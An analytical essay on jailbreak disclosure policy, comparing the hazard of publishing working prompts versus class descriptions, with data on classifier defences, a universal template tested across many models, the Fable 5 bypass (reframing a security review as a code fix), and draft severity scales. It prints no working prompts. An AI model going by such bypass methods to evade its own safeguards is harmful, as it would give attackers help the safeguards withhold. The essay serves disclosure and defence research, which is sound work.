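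The experiment was also an easier test of the defence than real attackers would pose. The altered attacks were still versions of strategies the classifier had seen, and the team didn't test a new, seventh strategy. No one tried to beat the updated classifier either, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might learn to. The method also depends on the developer noticing a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. It is better suited to preventing harms that require many exchanges with a jailbroken model than harms that could follow from a single answer.

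### What later classifiers have added

Work on classifiers from 2025 and 2026 confirms that a few examples help a lot, and that a classifier can do badly without them. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 harmful requests in three disguised forms and tested them on Llama Guard, a widely used input classifier. It caught 72 per cent of the plain requests, but only 50, 20 and 12 per cent of the three disguised forms. The team then built a classifier that detects messages unlike its training data and trains on them. It reached its best blocking rate after a median of two training updates, although the slowest case took 38. Llama Guard itself needed a median of only four once it had examples. These figures count training steps and leave out the time a company would need to test an update before releasing it.

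To measure how a jailbreak detector's accuracy changes over time, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. At first it missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 per cent. Retraining the detector every week on its own earlier judgements, with no new human labels, reduced the misses from 4 to 0.3 per cent, with one false alarm per thousand harmless queries. This worked because jailbreaks changed little from week to week.

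Weekly retraining fails when a jailbreak is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This monitor caught some attacks that the first detector had missed, but it did worse overall. We can learn little from the percentages about a determined attacker today, because the team assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and 2023 is a long time ago in this field. Piet and colleagues also criticise *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a system that checks both prompts and answers, for not dealing with jailbreaks that change over time.

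*DARWIN* (2026) presents a classifier that trains continuously against a program that keeps developing new attacks. It caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe cases across nine sets of tests, more than any of the systems it was compared with.

### Blocking the class along with the prompt

For the six strategies that Peng and colleagues tested, one prompt was enough for a classifier to block most new prompts of the same class, including altered ones. The argument that class descriptions are more hazardous depends on the rest of a class staying usable after a published prompt is blocked, which was largely untrue for these strategies. After such a fix, a new prompt that a reader writes from the class description will probably be blocked too, so the description loses much of its value along with the published prompt.

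The assumption is still partly true. If 1.3 per cent of attacks still succeed, someone who tries a hundred different prompts can expect about one success, unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account first. Classes that overlap with ordinary use are also likely to be harder to block. For example, a developer can't ban poems to stop harmful requests in verse, so the classifier has to detect the request inside the poem.

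A developer can also start from a published description alone, but has to write working examples first. Its staff can do this more easily than most attackers because they can test unlimited prompts on their own model without losing an account. Still, the work takes time, and attackers can use that time to write their own prompts. Sending a working prompt privately to the developer avoids this delay without giving attackers anything, so the prompt's defensive value is a weak reason to publish it.

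### Whether fixes are quick

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, since fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In its earlier review, Google said that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, that fully preventing them may be infeasible, and that staff find it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same one. Google left jailbreaks out again when it launched a new rewards programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class after a few examples.

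The two sides partly mean different things by a fix. Google's reasons concern making a model resist jailbreaks in general, which no developer has managed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean blocking a reported class of jailbreak, and the experiments support them on that. Both sides also have a position to defend. Google has to justify excluding jailbreaks from its rewards, while its critics want new reporting channels, which would be little use if developers couldn't fix what people reported.

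Barton-Cooper's own discovery offers a rough test. Starting in September 2025, he reported a universal jailbreak template to the affected developers he could reach. A year later, he published the results of testing 23 models from seven companies with the same 179 harmful requests, each inserted into the template. He counted an answer as a success only if an automatic grader gave it full marks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered all of the requests, but the newer Anthropic models he tested, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, answered none. Google's models improved more slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than 95 per cent of the requests, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered between a quarter and a third. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, answered nearly all of them. Barton-Cooper concluded that some developers had fixed the problem, while others kept releasing new models without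 addressing it.

The Anthropic results show that current methods can stop this template, so a fix does not require a scientific breakthrough. They are weaker evidence of how long a fix takes after a report. Barton-Cooper thinks better safety training combined with classifiers probably explains the results, and Anthropic might have made both improvements without hearing from him.

Grok's results come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In autumn 2025, Grok 4 was one of the models the template broke most reliably, but in the later test it answered only 11 per cent of the requests. Its developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), seems to have strengthened a model that was already in use. The company has not confirmed that it was responding to Barton-Cooper's report, which got only an automatic reply.

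The newer Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer, which was incomplete, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the same model. Unless SpaceXAI improved its safeguards between the two tests, it had blocked one template while many other combinations of familiar techniques still worked. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute, because a developer can stop a particular jailbreak fairly quickly but needs much longer to make a model robust.

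How quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak also depends on how much it wants to. Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 while the model was offline and under US export controls, an incentive that few jailbreak reports create. Existing safeguards matter too, because a company that already runs classifiers can retrain them, while one that has none must build them first. The particular developer's safeguards and its record of fixing earlier reports are therefore a much better guide to how long a jailbreak class will remain usable than an industry average.

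### If the variants are unlimited, does disclosure help anyone?

In November 2025, the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox argued that publishing successful attack prompts makes nobody safer. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) quotes her reasons and replies to them. She says these attacks can't be patched, and that hardening a system against even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly infinite number of variants. An attacker can also keep changing a published prompt until it works again. The exchange is about prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes an AI application follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks.

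Miessler, who works in security, replies that an incomplete defence can still be worth having. He argues that stopping 50 to 90 per cent of attacks would reduce the risk significantly, and that defenders need to know how attacks are carried out to choose their controls. He compares Cox's argument with old objections to Metasploit, a public toolkit for exploiting software flaws. His percentages are illustrative, not measured, but they are lower than what the retrained classifier achieved in *Rapid Response*.

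Disclosure can still be useful even though, as Cox says, the variants are unlimited. Variants of one class share features that a classifier can learn, so the number of possible prompts matters less than the number of classes and how different they are. Cox's point about attackers who start from a published prompt is stronger, since a readable prompt usually reveals its class. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who are pessimistic for more technical reasons. They expect defence against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can reliably tell who is speaking to them.

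Miessler is more cautious in practice than his argument might suggest. He says that he and others who test AI systems for a living may share a technique or a new class of attack, but do not release the specific prompts that worked against customers. His reply is therefore a good case for explaining how attacks work, but a much weaker one for publishing working prompts.

Some defenders who need that explanation are unlikely to receive a private report. Yang and colleagues began their project with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. A researcher who found a new jailbreak would probably tell the model's developer and not think to tell Transurban. A company like Transurban could use a public description of the jailbreak class to write its own test prompts and check whether its filters stop them. Testing a single working prompt would be quicker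 but would cover much less.

### Copies that nobody can update

A developer's fixes don't reach the open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs such a copy for its customers can add an updated classifier in front of it, but someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to add one.

Open-weight models are also easier to jailbreak, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies. Barton-Cooper's results also suggest this, although two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, resisted his template much better than DeepSeek's models did. Developers can therefore make new releases harder to jailbreak, but this doesn't protect older copies.

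The claim that a class description is more hazardous to publish than a working prompt depends partly on the prompt being blocked after publication. That won't happen with these open-weight models, so the prompt lasts as long as the description and is much easier to use. A template would be worse still, since it would give everyone with a copy of the model a permanent way to get harmful requests answered. The main counterargument is that people with the right skill and equipment can retrain the model to stop refusing, so they have little need for either publication. The published prompt mainly helps people who can't retrain the model.

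Many jailbreaks work on several models, so a researcher who waits for one company to fix its hosted model may still publish a prompt that works on open-weight models. To find out, the researcher has to test the prompt on them too, including older ones that people still use.

### Training against the published prompts

Published prompts can also make a developer's safeguards look better than they are. If the developer adds them to its training data and then tests the model on the same prompts or similar ones, the score will rise even if the model is no better at resisting other attacks. MLCommons keeps the attacks in its benchmark secret partly for this reason. Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard, which has a reported accuracy of up to 95 per cent, caught as little as 12 per cent of one type of attack absent from its training data.

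Barton-Cooper's template combined only techniques that other researchers had already published. Developers had had years to train against each one, but the combination still worked on most of the models he tested. Training against known prompts one by one had apparently not taught those models to resist a mixture.

Image recognition researchers have faced the same difficulty for longer. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, yet *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that anyone with full access to an image classifier can still find such inputs easily. Attackers don't have that access to a hosted language model, so the comparison may be too pessimistic for companies that keep their parameters private. It fits open-weight models better.

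A developer is less likely to overestimate a fix if it tests the fix on prompts it didn't train on. A researcher who has several working prompts from one class can help by sending some for training and holding back the rest until the developer believes the problem is solved. Publishing all of them would prevent this test, because the developer could then train on every one. If the researcher publishes a description of the class instead, other people can still test the fix by using the description to write new prompts.

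## Checking what attackers already know or could find

Publishing a jailbreak adds to misuse only if attackers get something they would not otherwise have had, or get it sooner. Suppose a jailbreak class will keep working for a year, and attackers would have found it on their own after two months. Publishing it today adds two months of misuse. If nobody else would have found it, publishing adds the whole year. To judge the hazard of a write-up, researchers have to estimate how much misuse would have happened without it, which they cannot observe after publishing.

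The same test applies to a working prompt, but because its exact wording is nearly always new, the test is whether attackers would soon have had another prompt that does the same job anyway.

Attackers may also be able to get the same harmful help without the jailbreak, for instance from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's draft scale scores this as "capability gain", separately from discoverability, which is how easily attackers could obtain the technique. A researcher has to consider both, because even a completely new technique may give attackers nothing useful. Old techniques may also give them a great deal of help when used on a more capable model.

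### Four checks

The literature is the easiest place to start. A researcher should search for a technique's mechanism as well as its name, since others may have described it in different words. Barton-Cooper searched only after he had a working template, and found that other researchers had already documented every technique in it.

An earlier publication counts as a match only if it gives as much detail as the planned one. A passing mention of a family of jailbreaks doesn't mean that a full explanation of one mechanism is already public. Earlier results may also concern models that nobody uses any more, or may be wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4, and mostly got empty or incoherent answers. An attacker who reads the literature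 therefore finds many candidate jailbreaks but little reliable guidance on which ones work.

Next, the researcher can search forums and chat servers for signs that people are already using the technique, though asking about it there could reveal it. Finding it in use is strong evidence that attackers have it, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that they don't, because criminals have good reason to keep an effective jailbreak secret. The developer can check better than an outsider because it may have records of the conversations.

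Governments can also find it hard to establish what attackers already know. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that US officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon found. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. A researcher can conclude very little from this unconfirmed suspicion, though confirmation would have shown that at least one capable attacker didn't need a publication to use the jailbreak.

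Independent discovery is better evidence because it shows directly that silence would not have kept the idea secret. Barton-Cooper built his template in September 2025. A jailbreaker known as Pliny separately developed a similar approach slightly later and posted a prompt that worked on GPT-5.2. Barton-Cooper takes the coincidence as a sign of a natural weakness that developers should investigate and patch. Even if he had told no one about the approach, attackers could have read about it fairly soon.

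Two discoverers are a small sample, and both were unusually good at finding jailbreaks. They also arrived at a similar approach but not the same template, so this is better evidence that others could find the class than that they could find either prompt. But researchers hear only about discoverers who publish or report what they find, so the true number may be higher.

If nobody else seems to have found the class, the time it took to find is a rough guide to how soon somebody will. Barton-Cooper needed two to three hours to get his jailbreak working reliably on one model, then about three days to confirm that it worked, without adaptation, on three of the four leading models he tried. His starting prompt, written for a different safety project, already had several of the features he needed, so someone starting from nothing would probably have taken longer.

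Professional teams can be just as fast against better-defended models. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said his team had a jailbreak for single questions to Fable 5 "within a few hours of access" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team spent two more days extending it to work some of the time when the model was using tools over several steps. By contrast, the Institute's boundary-point attack took weeks even to reproduce.

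These times mean little without a record of who did the work and what they started with. Work that took the Institute's team a few hours could take a beginner months, or a beginner might never manage it. Still, if a competent person found a jailbreak class in an afternoon with ordinary access, other people will probably find it soon. If specialists needed months, withholding the details may delay attackers long enough for developers to prepare a fix.

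### The defence that a technique was already public

Researchers often justify publishing a jailbreak by pointing out that the technique was already known. In *ADVERSA*, for example, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. He withheld the prompts because exact templates could give attackers "operational uplift" without a matching benefit to research. But he notified none of the three developers before publication, arguing that he had found no new technical vulnerability and that the literature already described the class.

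That is a reasonable argument for describing the class in public, but a much weaker one for not telling the developers. They surely knew that such jailbreaks existed, but may not have known that particular versions still worked on their current models. The study was a small pilot, with one conversation for each combination of request and model, and Owiredu-Ashley warns readers not to treat its percentages as stable. Even so, all three AI judges gave the harmful answer the highest possible score in each of the three first-round successes, and a developer would presumably want to know that.

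His two decisions are also somewhat in tension. If attackers could learn something from the exact wording that isn't in the literature, developers could too, and he could have sent it to them privately at no risk to the public. He also lists the attacker model, which writes jailbreak prompts automatically, as part of his release. The general techniques may already have been public, but that model was not, so the defence doesn't cover it.

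Souly and colleagues had used a more careful version of the same reasoning in 2024, for the harmful answers that jailbroken models give. They chose 313 forbidden questions to which a person with internet access could find a good answer within an hour. In their view, publishing a model's answers would then create no information hazard, because readers could easily find the information themselves. The one-hour limit is useful because other people can dispute it or check whether a particular question meets it. Without a limit, "already public" could describe a technique on the first page of search results or one in an appendix that few people have read.

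A paper can help attackers by collecting techniques in one place, even when each one is easy to find. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The best single method averaged a little over 0.7 on each model. An attacker who tried all 37 on every question and kept the best answer would have averaged at least 0.95.

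Those models are now old, and anyone who made 37 attempts at each question on a well-monitored service today would risk losing their account. Taking the highest of 37 scores also exaggerates the gain somewhat, because an automatic grader sometimes scores a poor answer too highly. But the collection was clearly more effective than its best single item, and a researcher who gathers scattered techniques in one place has done some of an attacker's searching.

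A paper can help attackers even more by naming the technique that works. Most of the 37 jailbreaks produced poor answers, often much worse than their inventors had claimed. A reader who knows which few are worth trying can skip the rest, as FAR.AI's expert did. The most useful sentence in a paper for an attacker may be one stating that a particular old technique still works on a particular new model, even though it discloses no new technique. Such a sentence also draws the attention of people who had never thought of looking.

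Known techniques can also succeed in new combinations. Barton-Cooper's template combined known techniques and got full answers to between 84 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests on the nine most vulnerable models he tested. Someone who knew all the techniques would still have had to discover that this combination worked.

Barton-Cooper relied on the "already public" defence for only part of what he had. He publicly named the component techniques and cited the papers that describe them, but withheld the template and the details of how the techniques fit together. He offered an unredacted account to AI safety institutes and affected developers on request. He still worried that someone might be able to reconstruct a similar attack from the public version. His division seems about right to me as a general pattern, or at least it is hard to think of a better one, because the defence covers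 what a reader could already have looked up, which did not include the combination.

A researcher should check separately whether attackers already know or could find each item in a write-up. A dozen papers may describe the jailbreak class, while the ranking of its variants, the combination that works and the names of the vulnerable models are all new.

### Claude Fable 5, where the class was nearly the prompt

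Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials that Thursday night to share a report on how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards.

The most detailed public account of the technique comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. The model refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

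Describing this technique almost inevitably gives away the prompt. The request was a few ordinary words that programmers type every day, and the headline of Kahn's (2026) Fortune story quoted them in full. Publishing the class and withholding the prompt would not have kept it from attackers. Comparing the hazards of the two is therefore pointless here, and the hazard depends on what Fable 5 gave attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

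The government acted before anyone had settled that question in public. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to see when the model would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 that evening. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after a 19-day suspension (Miami Herald, 2026).

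Anthropic objected that the jailbreak made almost no difference to what attackers could do. On the day of the letter, it said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. On 30 June, it added that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws in its tests. It also said that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code from Amazon's report, which its earlier statement had not mentioned.

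Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making the same argument, that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their judgement carries some weight about AI models in general, but it doesn't independently confirm what Amazon found because, as Moussouris acknowledges, her colleagues had not read the report.

The administration saw the jailbreak as a way into a far more dangerous model. An official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass affected the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. In his view, a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious. Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief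 executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who denies any refusal and says the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. It also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full capabilities of the more advanced model. Three days after release, that would be remarkably fast independent discovery, but Axios reports only that at least five other companies called officials, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes anything close to full access.

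The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5 with what other models could produce. The government was worried about what else the same request might get from a model with exceptional underlying hacking ability. Anthropic's tests are good evidence on the first question, although the company had an interest in the result. It also says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. A better test would check whether Fable 5, when prompted with the technique, finds flaws that weaker models can't.

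We don't know whether the government came to agree with Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of "diversion risks", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Moussouris had argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need to make the same request. Anthropic's new classifier does block that request, but the company then sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests are right, the block barely hinders an attacker looking for flaws like those in Amazon's report.

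## Comparing a class description with a working prompt

For most jailbreaks, unlike the one in Fable 5, the class description and the working prompt are clearly different texts. The prompt has more users and the description usually lasts longer, so a rough way to compare them is to multiply three numbers:

misuse opportunity = people who want to misuse the model × share of them who can use the text × days it keeps working

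The result is in person-days. One person who can use a jailbreak for ten days counts as ten person-days, as do ten people who can use it for one day. The formula measures the opportunity for misuse, not harm, since someone who could misuse a model on a given day may well not do so.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured these three numbers for a real jailbreak, so this example uses invented ones. It shows which assumptions the ranking depends on, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the risk.

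Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a hosted model. If a researcher publishes a working prompt, 90 per cent of them can use it until the developer blocks it after 7 days, which gives 1,000 × 0.90 × 7 = 6,300 person-days of potential misuse. If the researcher publishes a class description instead, only 5 per cent can turn it into a working prompt, but the class keeps working for 180 days, which gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 180 = 9,000 person-days. In this example, the description is a little over 40 per cent more hazardous.

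If both texts reach the same readers, audience size doesn't affect the ranking. Eighteen times as many people can use the prompt as can use the description, but the class lasts nearly 26 times as long as the prompt. The description ranks as more hazardous because the difference in duration is larger than the difference in users.

The description is only slightly more hazardous, though. The two would be equally hazardous if 3.5 per cent of the 1,000 could convert the description, and no researcher today can reliably tell whether the share is 3 per cent or 5. The prompt would also be more hazardous if the developer took 11 days to block it instead of 7, or if the class lasted four months instead of six.

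The seven-day figure also holds only if the prompt becomes useless everywhere once one developer has blocked it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker whose request fails on one model can take it to another. If the prompt works on several models, the count should run until it stops working on the last useful one.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the totals, in person-days, respond to different assumptions. Everything not mentioned in a row stays as in the first example.

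| Change to the example | Working prompt | Class description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| 3% infer the class from the prompt | 11,490 | 9,000 |
| 3% infer the class, and a class-level fix comes after 14 days | 6,510 | 700 |
| Nobody can block anything for 180 days | 162,000 | 9,000 |
| One reader converts the description and shares a template that works for 7 days | 6,300 | 14,950 |
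| Half can convert the description, and half can infer the class from the prompt | 92,800 | 90,000 |

The first example assumes that people learn only how to use the prompt. If 3 per cent of the 1,000 people also work out the class from it, those 30 people can write new prompts for the remaining 173 days after the developer blocks the original at the end of the first week. That adds 5,190 person-days, which makes the prompt's total higher than the class description's. Even 1.6 per cent would be enough.

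If as many people can infer the class from the prompt as can turn the description into a working prompt, publishing the prompt is always more hazardous. It gives those people everything the description would and gives everyone else a week of use. If 5 per cent can convert the description and 3 per cent can infer the class, the description can be more hazardous, but only if the class keeps working for more than about 305 days.

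A class-level fix after 14 days reduces the description's total to 700 person-days. The prompt's total falls only from 11,490 to 6,510, because the fix prevents nearly all the later misuse by people who inferred the class from the prompt but comes too late to prevent the first week's 6,300 person-days. Two weeks would be quick for such a fix, but Anthropic had a new classifier in place against the reported Fable 5 technique less than three weeks after the US government learned of it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) adds that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, independently verified Anthropic's figure for how often the classifier blocks the technique.

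This makes it somewhat doubtful that the prompt would fail after 7 days while the class survived for 180, as in the first example. A developer that can block a prompt within a week may well do it by retraining a classifier, which in experiments also stopped most new prompts of the same class. The class would then outlast the prompt by that much only if the developer had blocked little more than the prompt's wording, or if the class overlapped so much with ordinary use that a classifier could not separate them.

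If nobody blocks anything for 180 days, the prompt reaches 162,000 person-days and the description stays at 9,000. This is roughly what happens with an open-weight model, or with a developer who ignores reports. The ranking here would be the same for any number of days, because both texts last equally long and the prompt always has 18 times as many users.

Sharing supports the claim that a class description is more hazardous than a working prompt only when the prompt reveals little about its class. If one of the 50 people who can turn the description into a working prompt posts a template that works for a week, another 850 people can use the jailbreak during that week. That adds 5,950 person-days, and a second template posted after the first is blocked could add as many again. However, someone who has inferred the class from a published prompt can also write and share a template.

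The last row resembles the jailbreaks in verse, where a language model did many of the conversions in one pass. In that row, half of the people can turn the class description into a working prompt, and half can tell from a published poem that verse is the trick. The two totals differ by about 3 per cent, so choosing between the texts matters much less than deciding whether to publish either. Classes like the UK AI Security Institute's attack, which took a specialist weeks to reproduce, are at the other extreme. If one person in a thousand could convert a description of such a class, publishing it would add at most 180 person-days, and publishing the prompt would be far worse.

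### What the estimate leaves out

The formula also counts misuse that would have happened anyway. If attackers would have found the class after 60 days without the description, the description adds only 3,000 person-days. The prompt still adds 6,300 if nobody would have had an equivalent one during its first week. Describing a class that others will probably find soon is therefore unlikely to be the greater hazard, even if the class will keep working for years.

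A person-day also counts the same whether the jailbreak answers one question or any question. Someone with a narrow prompt has what they wanted after the first answer and gains little from the remaining six days. A fairer comparison is that a narrow prompt gives 900 people one answer, while the description lets 50 people ask whatever they like for six months. This supports the claim in a way the person-day totals don't reflect. The argument doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because the prompt's users can also ask whatever they like.

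The comparison also omits severity, and a day of getting a model to help with a nerve agent is far worse than a day of getting it to write insults. If both texts unlock the same requests, including severity raises both totals without changing their ranking, unless the people who can convert a description are also more dangerous, as they may be because they have more skill. If each of them did twice as much harm per day as the average user of the prompt, the two publications would be equally hazardous at a conversion share of about 1.75 per cent instead of 3.5. But skilled people are also the most likely to have found the class without help.

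The formula includes no benefit to defenders, although publication can change how long a jailbreak lasts. A public description may lead a slow developer to fix the class earlier, or let companies that build on the model test their own filters. The 180 days therefore depend partly on the decision to publish, and a researcher should estimate this duration separately for each planned text and for a private report.

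### Two draft scales for severity

Two draft scales are meant to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. The Forum's framework is open for comment until 21 December, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Both scales are modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

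Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking. A researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon can use the same axes, but neither scale includes a score for that case.

The axes are very similar. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write the second document.

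| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: nothing beyond existing tools. Top: expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences | Zero: nothing beyond existing models and tools. Three: about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | Zero: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: works on more kinds of attack | Zero: works for one action or target. Three: works in at least two unrelated categories without redesign |
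| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Low: needs skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | Zero: a knowledgeable person has to steer it. Three: a novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Zero: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Full: already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Zero: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. Three: anyone can look it up and use it |

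Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the company's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

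The Forum scores severity from capability gain and scope, and likelihood from ease of deployment and discovery. It adds the two scores to get a rating from low to critical.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it CJS-0, however widely known or easy to use it is. In the Forum's framework, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak scores above zero only if it gives them a better attack than they could buy. A zero means that the developer's usual policies and ordinary security ratings are enough to deal with the report, not that the developer should ignore it.

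This score also depends on the quality of the output. Anthropic lowers it when a jailbreak produces many answers but only some of them work, because the attacker then has to supply the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum uses a different baseline for each end of its capability axis. The low end depends on what other tools can do, and the high end on what the same model could do without safeguards. A complete bypass of a model that is no better at hacking than its rivals could seem to fit both ends. Presumably it should get the lower score, since the Forum treats a jailbreak that offers no gain over the alternatives as meaningless for its purposes. The dispute over Fable 5 was about much the same difference in baselines.

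### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, with mixed results. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS gives vendors, security teams and regulators a common language but is a bad way to decide what to repair first, because it doesn't account for whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or can even reach it. It cites research that found choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS scores with a decision procedure that accounts for more of the circumstances.

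A jailbreak score has the same weakness if it describes only the technique. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a disaster in a model that can act on a company's live systems. A researcher therefore also needs to know where people use the model.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that the companies whose models are being assessed should own the scale. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The publication's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in this preference. Still, the companies do have a conflict of interest, because a developer that wants to keep selling a model has a reason to find that a jailbreak adds little to existing tools. That finding would lower the capability gain score,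 which has the most influence on the result.

### Which scores publication can change

Both scales rate jailbreaks rather than texts about them, but they can still help in deciding whether to publish. Capability gain and breadth depend on the model and the technique, so publication doesn't change them. It can change the other two factors. A class description raises discoverability by making the technique easier to obtain. A template or a working prompt does the same and also reduces the effort needed to use the technique.

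Discoverability corresponds roughly to the formula's number of would-be attackers who have the technique, and ease of weaponization to the share of them who can use it. Capability gain and breadth help measure how much harm a person-day could do, which the formula leaves out. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", and on a logarithmic scale each extra point stands for a multiplication, so adding scores is somewhat like multiplying the formula's numbers. But neither scale has an axis for how many days the jailbreak will last.

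An invented finding shows how the scores change. Suppose a researcher spends two months and a large sum on testing, and finds a jailbreak that makes a hosted coding agent exploit some flaws that other public models cannot. The same jailbreak also makes the agent write malware. A skilled person has to steer the agent through each attack, but the researcher has built a template that does the steering and has shown it to nobody. On the Forum's axes, plausible scores would be:

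| Forum's axis, 0 to 3 | Before publication | After a class description | After a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The description adds two points and the template adds six. These sums measure only how far the scores move and are not ratings on the Forum's low-to-critical scale. The description gets 2 for ease of discovery because most readers could not use it, and the Forum reserves 3 for techniques that anyone can look up and use. Another rater might well choose 1, especially if the description only names a broad family.

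Anthropic's draft scale would probably assign more of the increase to the description than the Forum's framework would, because a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability. A description detailed enough to reveal the technique would raise that score to its maximum, so publishing the template afterwards could raise only the score for ease of weaponization. The draft doesn't specify how much detail a text must give for the technique to count as public.

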